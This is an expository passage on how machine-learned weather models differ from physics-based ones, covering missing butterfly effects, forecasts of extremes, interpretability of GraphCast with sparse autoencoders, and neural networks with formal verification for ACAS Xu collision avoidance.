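The second task should be practically impossible, because the atmosphere is dissipative: friction and mixing keep smoothing out differences. Heat in a metal bar shows why this matters. If the temperature varies along the bar in ripples, conduction shrinks each ripple by a factor of

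$$e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

after time t, where κ depends on the metal and k is larger for shorter ripples. In the time a long ripple takes to shrink to 37 percent of its height, a ripple one-tenth as long shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴³. A program that runs the equation backwards has to multiply the short ripple by 10⁴³ to recover it, and it multiplies any rounding error at that scale by the same amount. When the researchers ran physical equations backwards, the solutions did blow up almost at once.

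The backward network did not, and its predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. "Useful" here means a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal in the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up.

The result also held for networks trained on PlaSim output, which observations do not correct. It is therefore probably not due only to the observational corrections that keep ERA5 from being a purely physical system. In both cases, the past was harder to predict than the future, especially in the tropics, where dissipation is stronger. The networks therefore learned some of the difference between past and future, but far less than exists in the real atmosphere.

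### The missing butterfly effect

Small differences grow in learned weather models, which is what people often mean by the "butterfly effect". What meteorologists call the real butterfly effect is a stronger property of the atmosphere, in which smaller errors grow faster. These errors grow first in small, quick processes such as thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems. Better measurements therefore extend forecasts by less and less, and there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

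To test for this, researchers start several forecasts from almost identical states and measure how quickly their winds diverge. In the physics-based model ICON, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Tobias Selz and George Craig showed in 2023 that a learned model did not reproduce this rapid growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in all their weather networks, forward and backward. Differences of every size grew at the same, slower rate.

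In a model where errors of every size doubled every two days, cutting the starting error to a thousandth would add about 20 days to a forecast. An agency that used such a model to decide whether a better satellite network was worth the money would probably overestimate the benefit. Like the model of the bedroom in Dübendorf, the weather model could make good everyday predictions and still be wrong about the effect of a change.

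### An experiment with fast and slow variables

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that meteorologists use as a miniature atmosphere. It has eight slow variables, X, arranged in a ring, which stand for large weather systems. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, Y, which stand for small-scale processes. With the standard constants, the equations are

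$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = 20 - X_i + (X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1} - \sum_{j} Y_{i,j}$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt} = -10\,Y_{i,j} - 100\,(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})\,Y_{i,j+1} + X_i$$

The products pass disturbances around the ring. The terms −X and −10Y represent friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables. The number 20 represents a constant supply of energy, and the last term in each equation links the two scales.

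The advantage of this system is that the researchers could decide exactly how much of it a network saw. They trained twelve networks of the same design, half forward and half backward. Some saw only the slow variables and others saw everything, in steps equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. The two extremes came out as follows:

| | Slow variables only, 6-hour steps | All variables, 36-minute steps |
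|---|---|---|
| Forecast error for the slow variables | low | about 7 times higher |
| Predicting the past | works | blows up |
| Growth of small differences | same rate at every size | faster for smaller ones |

The networks with the most complete data behaved most like the equations and gave the worst forecasts. The researchers explain this by coarse-graining, the omission of small and fast processes from training data. A network trained on coarse-grained data can still learn the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, but it has no fast variables in which a small error could grow rapidly. In the true system, small errors in the slow variables grew about eight times as fast as in the coarse network.

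Another possible explanation is that a network with 36-minute steps takes ten times as many steps as one with 6-hour steps, so its errors can build up more, as they did in the bedroom and orbit models. But this can't be the full explanation, because the networks given only the slow variables kept most of their coarse behaviour even with 36-minute steps.

The same researchers then looked for the effect in a real weather model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the growth of small differences came to resemble the butterfly effect, and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

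This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 result. The 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, and nobody could add the missing small scales to ERA5 to separate the two explanations. The network also behaved unphysically near the poles and produced too much variation at small scales. In physics-based models, small differences grow fastest where it is raining, but in the network they did not necessarily do so. Some of the rapid growth may therefore come from instability in the network.

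If the explanation is right, learned models forecast well partly because of the physics they leave out. Beucler and colleagues similarly suggest that many successful models in effect filter out fine detail, which keeps long forecasts stable. Meteorologists already leave some physics out of many physics-based models by removing sound waves from the equations. But sound waves hardly affect the weather, whereas small, fast processes affect it a great deal. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that leaving these processes out may be part of why learned models struggle with unprecedented storms.

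### Storms and records beyond the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model could forecast "gray swan" cyclones, which are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an early learned model, on all ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone removed. They then used both versions to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

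The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained only on weak cyclones could not forecast strong ones. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for just one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from those in other basins. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* follows up this idea using Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024.

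Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested a wider range of events. They took local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and checked how well models forecast later events that broke them. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast did better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other learned models, which predicted too few records and underestimated their size. The underestimate grew with the margin by which a record was broken. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), the statistician Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

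Two groups have since objected to the comparison. The learned models in it each give a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. If the average outcome for tomorrow is 39 °C, with a small chance of 41 °C, a perfect forecast of the average will be two degrees too low when the temperature reaches 41 °C. A study that selects record-breaking days will always find such a forecast too low, and increasingly so for bigger records. The physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes reaches the extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the objection. It applied the same statistical recalibration to every model and found that GraphCast and FuXi then carried the most information about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

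Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles from the learned models with a physics-based ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast. In London on 19 July 2022, during a heatwave that broke the local record, the temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the learned models had forecast a substantial chance of a temperature close to the one observed. The simple statistical correction missed as few records as the learned models did, but the learned models still estimated the probability of a record more accurately.

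This result depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own starting states for 2022, the type of data on which the two learned models had their final training. These contain about 796,000 heat records, counting each grid cell at each time separately, and ERA5 contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When they checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead. The learned models did better again when checked against temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 predicted station records 10 to 19 percent better than the physics-based ensemble, but about half of the records were still hotter than anything it forecast.

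In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with four learned ensembles and pushed the thresholds well beyond the old records. The learned models did better for heat and cold in almost every setting, and their lead for heat grew as the thresholds became more extreme. For wind the results were mixed, and one small model was worse throughout.

Two days ahead, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from days without a record, when it gave a lower probability to a record than the physics-based ensemble did. When records did occur, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ones. At the most extreme threshold there were only 28 cases, and the physics-based ensemble was easy to beat because it predicted such heat about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but it is not evidence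 that a model can predict heat beyond the range of its training data.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones. The operational learned models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near these cyclones than across the globe as a whole.

These findings are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record for London may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole world, so their model had no examples from other regions to learn from. The evidence that learned models do poorly on local records now looks weak, at least for temperature. Forecasting an event stronger than any in the training data is a different problem, and in the best controlled experiment on it, an older model failed.

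### Tests of physical consistency

A forecast can have only small errors in wind, temperature and pressure individually, yet combine the three in a physically impossible way. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found a hint of this in a series of Atlantic storms in February 2020. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted surface winds at least as well as the average of ECMWF's ensemble, but their errors in physically linked quantities were less closely related than the physics-based model's.

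In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured physical relationships between variables in forecasts of 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones. They calculated 25 quantities that combine several variables, such as the wind that geostrophic balance implies or the rate at which winds gather moisture, and compared each forecast with ERA5. On a scale of 0 to 100, six learned models scored between 35.5 and 46.0, and the American physics-based model GFS scored 26.8.

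It would be surprising if programs that solve the equations really had less physical structure than networks that do not. The learned models started from ERA5 and were scored against it, whereas GFS started from its own analysis. When scored against its own analyses, GFS rose to 30.3 but was still behind. The physics score also largely follows ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89 between the models' rankings on the two, so it is most informative where they differ. For the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10 percent of each other on all 15 basic measures, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart.

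A stricter test is to change part of the state and see whether the rest responds. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) ran four learned models for 30 days, until their forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the models' temperatures with the true ones every six hours but did not correct the winds. Temperature determines the thickness of the layers of air, which determines the pressure pattern, and geostrophic balance links the pressure to the wind. If a model has learned these links, its winds should move back towards the true ones.

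Across the experiments with inserted temperatures or winds, all four models improved the other variables, by amounts ranging from 20.5 percent for GraphCast to 52 percent for Prithvi WxC, a model developed by IBM and NASA. GraphCast also became unstable when the researchers replaced the temperature at all 37 of its levels, but not when they left out the top 11. True temperatures combined with month-old winds are unlike anything in the training data, so the instability may have more to do with the strange input than with missing physics. The corrected winds are good evidence that the models have learned real physical relationships.

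Passing any number of such tests would not prove that a model has the right dynamics, because, as Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, many different sets of dynamics can satisfy the same physical constraints. They looked in ERA5 for wave patterns that predict how the winter circulation high above the Arctic will develop, then checked whether forecasts by Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu preserved these relationships. Each model departed from them in a different way, which ordinary forecast errors had not revealed. All these tests are based on models' outputs, but other researchers have begun to examine the features inside GraphCast.

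### What the physics still supplies

If a weather centre switched off its physics-based model today, it would soon have trouble running a learned one. Beucler and colleagues list three ways in which learned models depend on physics-based ones. Physics-based models produce the reanalyses used to train and test learned models. In most cases, they also produce the starting states for learned forecasts. For forecasts several weeks ahead, learned models often take physics-based forecasts as inputs. A few newer systems, such as Aardvark Weather and GraphDOP, forecast directly from observations, but those observations have also been processed using physical models.

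Meteorologists therefore still understand the atmosphere. They have the equations, and they used them to design the tests that exposed the missing butterfly effect. However, they don't know how the learned models produce more accurate forecasts. They could also lose their knowledge of the atmosphere if forecasting centres stopped maintaining the physics-based models, but the centres have a strong reason to keep them because the learned models depend on them for starting states.

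Hybrid models also keep the equations. Google's NeuralGCM solves them for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. In the wind equation above, the program calculates the rotation and pressure terms, and the network supplies F. This division is sensible because physicists have only approximations for F.

Chen and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with three purely learned ensembles in forecasts from a single starting date in June 2021. In the atmosphere, energy tends to pass from smaller to larger swirls of air, and only NeuralGCM reproduced this. But it had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres, and the smallest differences between its forecasts shrank at first when they should have grown quickly. Part of the reason may be its grid, which has cells about 150 km wide and is much coarser than the other three models' grids. NeuralGCM's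 equations cover the large scales, so they do not restore a butterfly effect that begins in the small ones.

A small model by Singh, Lavda and Kalousis (2026), in *Climate Physics Dynamic Matching*, shows another way to divide the work:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla u \;-\; u\,(\nabla\cdot\mathbf{v}) \;+\; s$$

Here u is a weather variable such as temperature. The first term describes how a flow **v** carries u along, the second describes how u builds up where the flow converges, and s covers everything else, such as heating by the Sun. Networks supply **v** and s, and the equation fixes how they combine. The researchers can map each term separately for any forecast. But **v** is whatever flow makes the predictions fit, not the measured wind, so these maps may not show what the atmosphere is actually doing. The fitted constants in the hybrid model of the bedroom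 have the same problem. The model did better than two similar hybrids on a very coarse grid, but the researchers did not compare it with the leading forecasts.

The case for keeping equations is stronger for climate than for weather. Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days and collect thousands of such checks a year, but nobody has measurements from a world with twice the carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues conclude that learning the climate's response from observations alone appears infeasible. They want any learned climate model to take greenhouse gases and other causes of change as separate inputs, so that researchers can vary one at a time, and they want it tested on conditions outside its training data.

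## Inside a weather model: what its internal features represent

GraphCast's forecasts are consistent with some physical relationships, such as the link between temperature and wind, but we cannot tell from the forecasts alone how it computes them. Its 36.7 million weights are no easier to interpret than those of the gas-flow network. Several groups have therefore studied its activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a particular forecast.

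GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points, or nodes, and keeps a list of 512 numbers at each one. It fills in the lists from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then updates them in 16 layers, in which connected nodes exchange information. Finally, it converts them into a forecast for six hours ahead. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) reports that detecting tropical cyclones from any single one of the 512 numbers worked hardly better than chance.

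A likely reason is that networks store more concepts than they have numbers. This is possible if each concept is a pattern across all 512 numbers and the list at a node is the sum of the patterns for the concepts present there, so that each number mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the separate patterns from these sums.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

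MacMillan and Ouellette concentrated on layer 8, halfway through GraphCast. The version of their autoencoder that found cyclones best works like this:

1. Run GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5 weather, one six-hour forecast at a time, and record the 512 numbers at every node. This gives about 2.4 billion lists.
2. For each list **v**, compute 4,096 weighted sums, one per feature. Keep the 32 largest and set the rest to zero. The values that remain are the features' activations, z.
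3. Rebuild the list from those 32 features. Each feature has its own fixed pattern **d** of 512 numbers, and **b** is a constant list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_k z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

4. Adjust the patterns and the weights of the sums until the rebuilt lists are close to the originals.
5. Label the features by comparing where and when they are active with records of the weather.
6. Test a label by running GraphCast again with that feature switched off (ablation) or turned up (amplification).

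The loss in step 4 has two terms:

$$L = \|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|(\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}})-\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second brings "dead" features, which have not been among the top 32 for any of the last five million lists, back into use. They would otherwise stay dead, because training only improves features that are in use. The autoencoder uses the dead features to make a separate estimate, **ṽ**, of the main reconstruction's error, and the second term penalises errors in that estimate.

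Nothing in this loss makes the features sparse, because step 2 already does. Many other sparse autoencoders skip the top-32 rule and put sparsity into the loss instead:

$$L = \|\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The second term penalizes every unit of activation, so training switches off any feature that reduces the reconstruction error by less than the penalty it adds. The number λ sets the penalty per unit.

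Sparsity gives the method a chance of finding something meaningful. With 4,096 patterns available, the autoencoder could rebuild a list of 512 numbers exactly in endless ways. When it can use only 32 at a time, it rebuilds lists most accurately with patterns that recur in the data. But neither loss measures whether a pattern corresponds to anything in the weather, or whether GraphCast uses it.

### Cyclones, seasons and sea ice

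The best cyclone feature was active over storms in all the major ocean basins, and it followed Hurricane Ida in 2021 as it came ashore. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the cyclone area it finds, was 0.48 out of 1. If the two shares were equal, each would be about half. The score is far better than chance, since only about one node in 10,000 lay in a cyclone.

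MacMillan and Ouellette also found features for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. They found none for blocking, where an area of high pressure stays in place and diverts the usual flow of weather. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) used a different weather model, SONNY, and a modified autoencoder, and found a feature that peaked during a blocking heatwave over western Europe in June 2019. The closest match from a standard autoencoder on the same model was centred 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. So a weather model may represent a pattern even when an autoencoder finds no feature for it.

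Many GraphCast features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over rainforests in daylight, another over dry land in the early morning. These cycles are poor evidence that GraphCast learned anything, because they are already in the weather data it takes as input. When MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, its features had daily and yearly cycles too. But the trained model's most active features looked much more like weather patterns than those of the untrained model, which mostly marked fixed regions.

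Two features track the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, but note that they have found only a correlation. Many things near the poles rise and fall once a year, including temperature, which GraphCast does receive.

For cyclones, the researchers also changed the feature, raising or lowering its activation by 5, 10 or 50 percent at every step of a ten-day forecast of Ida. The storm strengthened when they raised it and weakened when they lowered it. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the wind. At moderate settings the altered storms kept this balance, with stronger winds matched by a steeper drop in pressure, but at the highest setting the storm grew out of control.

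This is good evidence that the feature affects predicted storm strength, but weaker evidence that it represents the balance of forces, because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the later layers may have corrected an unusual internal state.

Retraining the autoencoder would produce different features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on layer 8 that differed only in their random initialization, and compared them on 205 cyclones. The typical F1 score of the feature that best marked the storms' positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. In one of them, a different feature best followed the shape of the low pressure. In all five, several features shared the information about a storm.

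*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied this instability across many models. Features that recur from run to run carry most of the useful signal. The others differ individually between runs but tend to lie in the same region of the network's activity. GraphCast therefore probably contains the information about cyclones, but how that information is divided into features depends partly on the autoencoder.

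### Switching features off and turning them up

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether the features with physical labels are the ones that matter. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's trained autoencoder, which had also produced features tied to GraphCast's mesh. The mesh is built by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and nodes from the early divisions have more and longer connections. Some features are active at particular nodes whatever the weather.

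Gu and Last identified these features by rotating the input weather around the globe through five different angles. A feature that represents weather should move with it, but a mesh feature should stay in place, as six features did at every angle. Gu and Last then ablated features one at a time in forecasts from six dates in 2020. Ablating one of the mesh features raised the 48-hour error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, by 1.5 metres, or 19 percent.

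Switching off a feature that is always active puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, which could increase the error by itself. But Gu and Last also switched off a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land, and the error barely changed. So the mesh feature seems useful, though many other mesh features had smaller effects. Mesh features might help carry information between distant regions, but a preliminary test of this found almost no effect.

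Gu and Last also studied seven tropical cyclones that intensified rapidly, which GraphCast tends to underestimate. They chose one feature that is active where there is convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and one that is active where the air near the surface is spinning (vorticity). Within 1,500 km of each storm, they changed a feature's activation f to

$$f' = f + (\alpha-1)\,\max(f-f_{\text{normal}},\,0)$$

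where f_normal is its usual value at that place and season without a storm. Setting α to 0 removes the excess due to the storm, and setting it to 3 triples it.

Removing the excess made the storms deepen less, by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection features and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity features. Doing the same to control features, which are active equally often around the world, changed the storms by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it seems because there was hardly anything to remove: inside the storms, the control features had only about 2 percent of the activity of the convection features.

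Amplification made the storms deeper and often brought them closer to ERA5. The table gives the median error in central pressure over the seven storms:

| Forecast | Error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection feature, best α for each storm | 2.4 |
| Convection feature, α chosen from the other six storms | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature, best α for each storm | 2.5 |
| Vorticity feature, α chosen from the other six storms | 2.5 |
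| Statistical correction based on the other six storms | 2.3 |

With the best setting of α for each storm, amplifying convection cut the error by a median of 51 percent. But a forecaster can't know the best setting until the storm is over. When Gu and Last chose it from the other six storms, the forecasts became worse than GraphCast's unmodified ones. For example, the best α for Typhoon Haiyan was only 1.25, and using the 2.5 that suited the other storms raised its error from 1.8 to 7.5 hPa. Choosing the setting from other storms worked much better for the vorticity feature, because the highest setting they tried suited nearly every storm.

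The statistical correction adds the average shortfall in the other six storms, and it had the lowest median error of all the methods a forecaster could use. It changes only the reported pressure, whereas amplification changes the whole predicted storm. Its success still makes the other results harder to interpret, because GraphCast made these storms too weak and almost anything that deepens them will reduce the error. An improvement from amplifying a feature is therefore little evidence that the feature represents convection or spin. ERA5 is also a doubtful target, since its central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

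### From a label to an explanation

The label "cyclone" on a GraphCast feature only summarises when the feature is active. Amplifying the feature shows that later layers respond to it, but this reveals only a small part of how GraphCast forecasts cyclones. A full explanation would also include what makes the feature active and the rule by which later layers turn it into wind and pressure. The physical wind equation contains such a rule: doubling the pressure difference doubles the push on the air. MacMillan and Ouellette see the cyclone feature as a building block for such an explanation, which they leave to future work.

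A second problem is that a researcher who listed only the features with physical labels would have left out the mesh feature, although removing it damaged the global forecast more than removing the vorticity feature. Some of what GraphCast does may have no counterpart in meteorology, in which case no physical label will describe it.

Researchers can also study the mechanism by tracking how the forecast develops from layer to layer, without naming any features. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. GraphCast's last stage converts the final lists of numbers into weather maps, but it does not convert the lists from earlier layers correctly. The team therefore fitted a simple conversion for each layer that puts its lists into the form the last stage needs. The last stage then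 produces a map of the forecast as it stands after that layer.

The forecast improved with almost every layer in all three models. Early layers made broad, smooth corrections and later ones added detail. Even with all 16 layers skipped, GraphCast's error for most variables was 30 to 70 percent of the error of a forecast that assumes the weather does not change. The maps from early layers may be smooth partly because Beylich and colleagues fitted the conversions by minimizing squared error, which also smoothed the forecasts of early learned models.

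The cyclone features fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues found that from layer 8 onwards, the feature that best marked a storm's position matched its position six hours later more closely than its current one. So researchers now know roughly in what order GraphCast builds a forecast, but not what rules it applies at each step. None of these studies explains why learned weather models lack the butterfly effect.

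### Fluids, cells and proteins

The method has done worse on a simpler physical system. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, applied it to Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion weights trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They chose a kind with well-known equations, in which two-dimensional layers of fluid slide past each other. Their autoencoder had 22,528 features, too many to inspect by hand, so they ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls.

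The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10 percent of all features passed a threshold that only 1 percent should pass by chance. This may be partly because enstrophy mostly declines as the flow decays, so any feature that drifts steadily will correlate with it. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48.

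Early in the flow, the top features were active in very similar places in two different simulations. Later this similarity disappeared, and a feature could change completely from one moment to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether the inconsistency comes from Walrus, the autoencoder or how they ranked features. They advise caution about any claim that such a model has learned physics.

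In cell biology, many features could be labelled, but the labels revealed little about how genes regulate each other. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. About half of Geneformer's 82,525 features and a third of scGPT's 24,527 matched entries in biological databases, such as cell division or DNA repair. Ablating a labelled feature in Geneformer typically disturbed predictions for genes in that process 2.4 times as much as for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, possibly because the test used made-up activity levels.

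Biologists also want to know which genes control which. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time, including 48 that make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Turning down a gene nearly always changed some feature in Geneformer. But the features that changed corresponded to the genes the transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of the 48. Training the autoencoder on more types of cell raised the count to only 5.

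Geneformer seems to have learned which genes tend to be active together, much as the bedroom network learned that heating coincides with cold weather. The test may underestimate what Geneformer learned, since the database of known targets is incomplete and only 2.5 features on average responded to each change. Even so, a model can have a feature labelled "DNA repair" while containing very little information about what controls DNA repair.

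Protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, have given the most encouraging results. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that an earlier project, InterPLM, found thousands of features in the protein model ESM-2 that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. Biologists can check these matches in detail because they already know which amino acids form a binding site in many proteins. There is also some causal evidence. According to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), one group changed features in a protein model, which influenced the structures that the program ESMFold predicted from it.

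Labelling features is also becoming easier. For the newer protein model ESMC, GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind. A language model will nearly always produce a description when asked, just as symbolic regression always returns a formula, so a complete set of labels does not show that every feature has a meaning.

Posner and colleagues contrast the proteins with the cells and conclude that researchers using these methods are interpreting the model, not the world. The labels on the protein features can be trusted because the features mostly match things biologists had already discovered. A feature that matches nothing known could be a discovery or an accident of training, and researchers would need experiments on real proteins to find out which.

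## Aircraft collision avoidance: neural networks in place of a lookup table

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a new family of systems that steer aircraft away from mid-air collisions. Its designers worked out its decisions in advance and stored them in a large table. They then proposed replacing the table with small neural networks trained to imitate it. Anyone who has the table can count the networks' errors, whereas nobody has a complete list of right answers for checking a weather model or a protein model.

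### How the table was made

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to the drone every second. The first is "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed). The others are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

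Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how such tables are calculated. The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of choices whose results are partly random. They supply a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, which is very negative for a near collision and slightly negative for an alert. They also supply T(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows one second later. A computer then updates a score Q for every situation and action until the scores stop changing:

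$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a near collision scores −10,000 and a turn scores −10. If flying straight leads to a near collision in 1 case out of 500, and turning leads to one in 1 case out of 10,000, then flying straight scores about −20 and turning about −11, so the table advises a turn.

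A computer calculated every entry in the table from penalties and probabilities that people chose. An engineer puzzled by an advisory can look up the five scores and trace them back to those choices.

The lookup table was too large for older avionics, where it had to take up less than about 120 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A version thinned out by a factor of 180 still has 120 million situations with five scores each, which is over 2 GB. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

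### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to output the five scores. With ordinary squared error as the loss, it reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories. The best two scores are often close together, so a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network trained with this loss reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the turn advisories, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2 percent of all situations.

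The single network took up only 2.4 MB but ran fifty times slower than the table. The researchers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Only one runs at a time, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had practically the same rate of near collisions as the table (1.45 versus 1.47 per 10,000 encounters), but they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. A disagreement with the table is not always a fault, because the table rounds each situation to the nearest point on a grid, while a network's scores vary smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds before the table and avoided a near collision.

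The designers nearly lost a way to tune the system, though. They tune ACAS Xu by adjusting the scores during flight, for example by lowering the score for "clear of conflict" after a strong turn so that the alert does not end too early. The same adjustment had less effect on the networks, because their lopsided training penalty had widened the gap between the best score and the rest. Julian and colleagues found the cause after simulations showed too many reversals, and they had to retrain the networks to correct it.

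### Proving what a network will output

Simulations cover a finite number of encounters, but a network accepts any distance, angle and speed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to the 45 networks. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a range.

Reluplex relies on the fact that a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. If engineers knew which each unit was doing, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, so Reluplex delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible.

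A toy network adapted from the paper shows how. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Can y lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1? The search goes like this:

1. Start with every value at zero. The output is too low, so raise y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂. Raise h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ no longer equals ReLU(x). Raise x to 0.5.
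4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so h₂ should be zero, which it already is. Everything fits, and x = 0.5 is an example.

Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. Suppose x may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.5. Each hidden unit can output up to 1, so these limits alone would allow y to be as high as 2. Reluplex then has to split the problem into two cases, based on the first unit. If that unit passes its input on, x is not negative, the second unit outputs zero, and y is at most 1. If the first unit outputs zero, x is not positive, and y equals −x, which is again at most 1. The two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so y cannot reach 1.5.

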